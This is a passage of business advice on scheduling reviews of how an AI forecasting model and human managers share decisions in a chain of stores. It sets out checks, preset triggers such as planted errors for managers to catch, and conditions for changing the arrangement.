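People Managing People advises firms to put a date on reviewing where AI decides and where people do. The chain should also say beforehand which results would change the arrangement, or the directors may explain away whatever they find. Its plan might look like this:

| Check | When | Result that would change something |
|---|---|---|
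| Forecasts against outcomes | Every January | If recoveries are far from the forecasts two years running, the directors suspend the 0.40 rule |
| Reasons for overrides | Every quarter | If the same missing fact keeps appearing, analysts add it to the model |
| Planted errors | Spread over the year | If managers catch fewer than half, the chain stops treating their approval as a check |
| Unaided cases | One review in ten | If managers' accuracy keeps falling, they get more practice or a specialist takes over |

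The chain should bring the review forward if, for example, it gets a new version of the model, a large competitor enters the market or the last manager who remembers working without the software leaves. After a review, the chain may also give the model more work. If the model keeps performing better alone than with the area manager's approval, and the mistakes she prevents are no more serious than the ones she adds, the chain should stop asking her to approve each forecast and let her spend the time in the branches.
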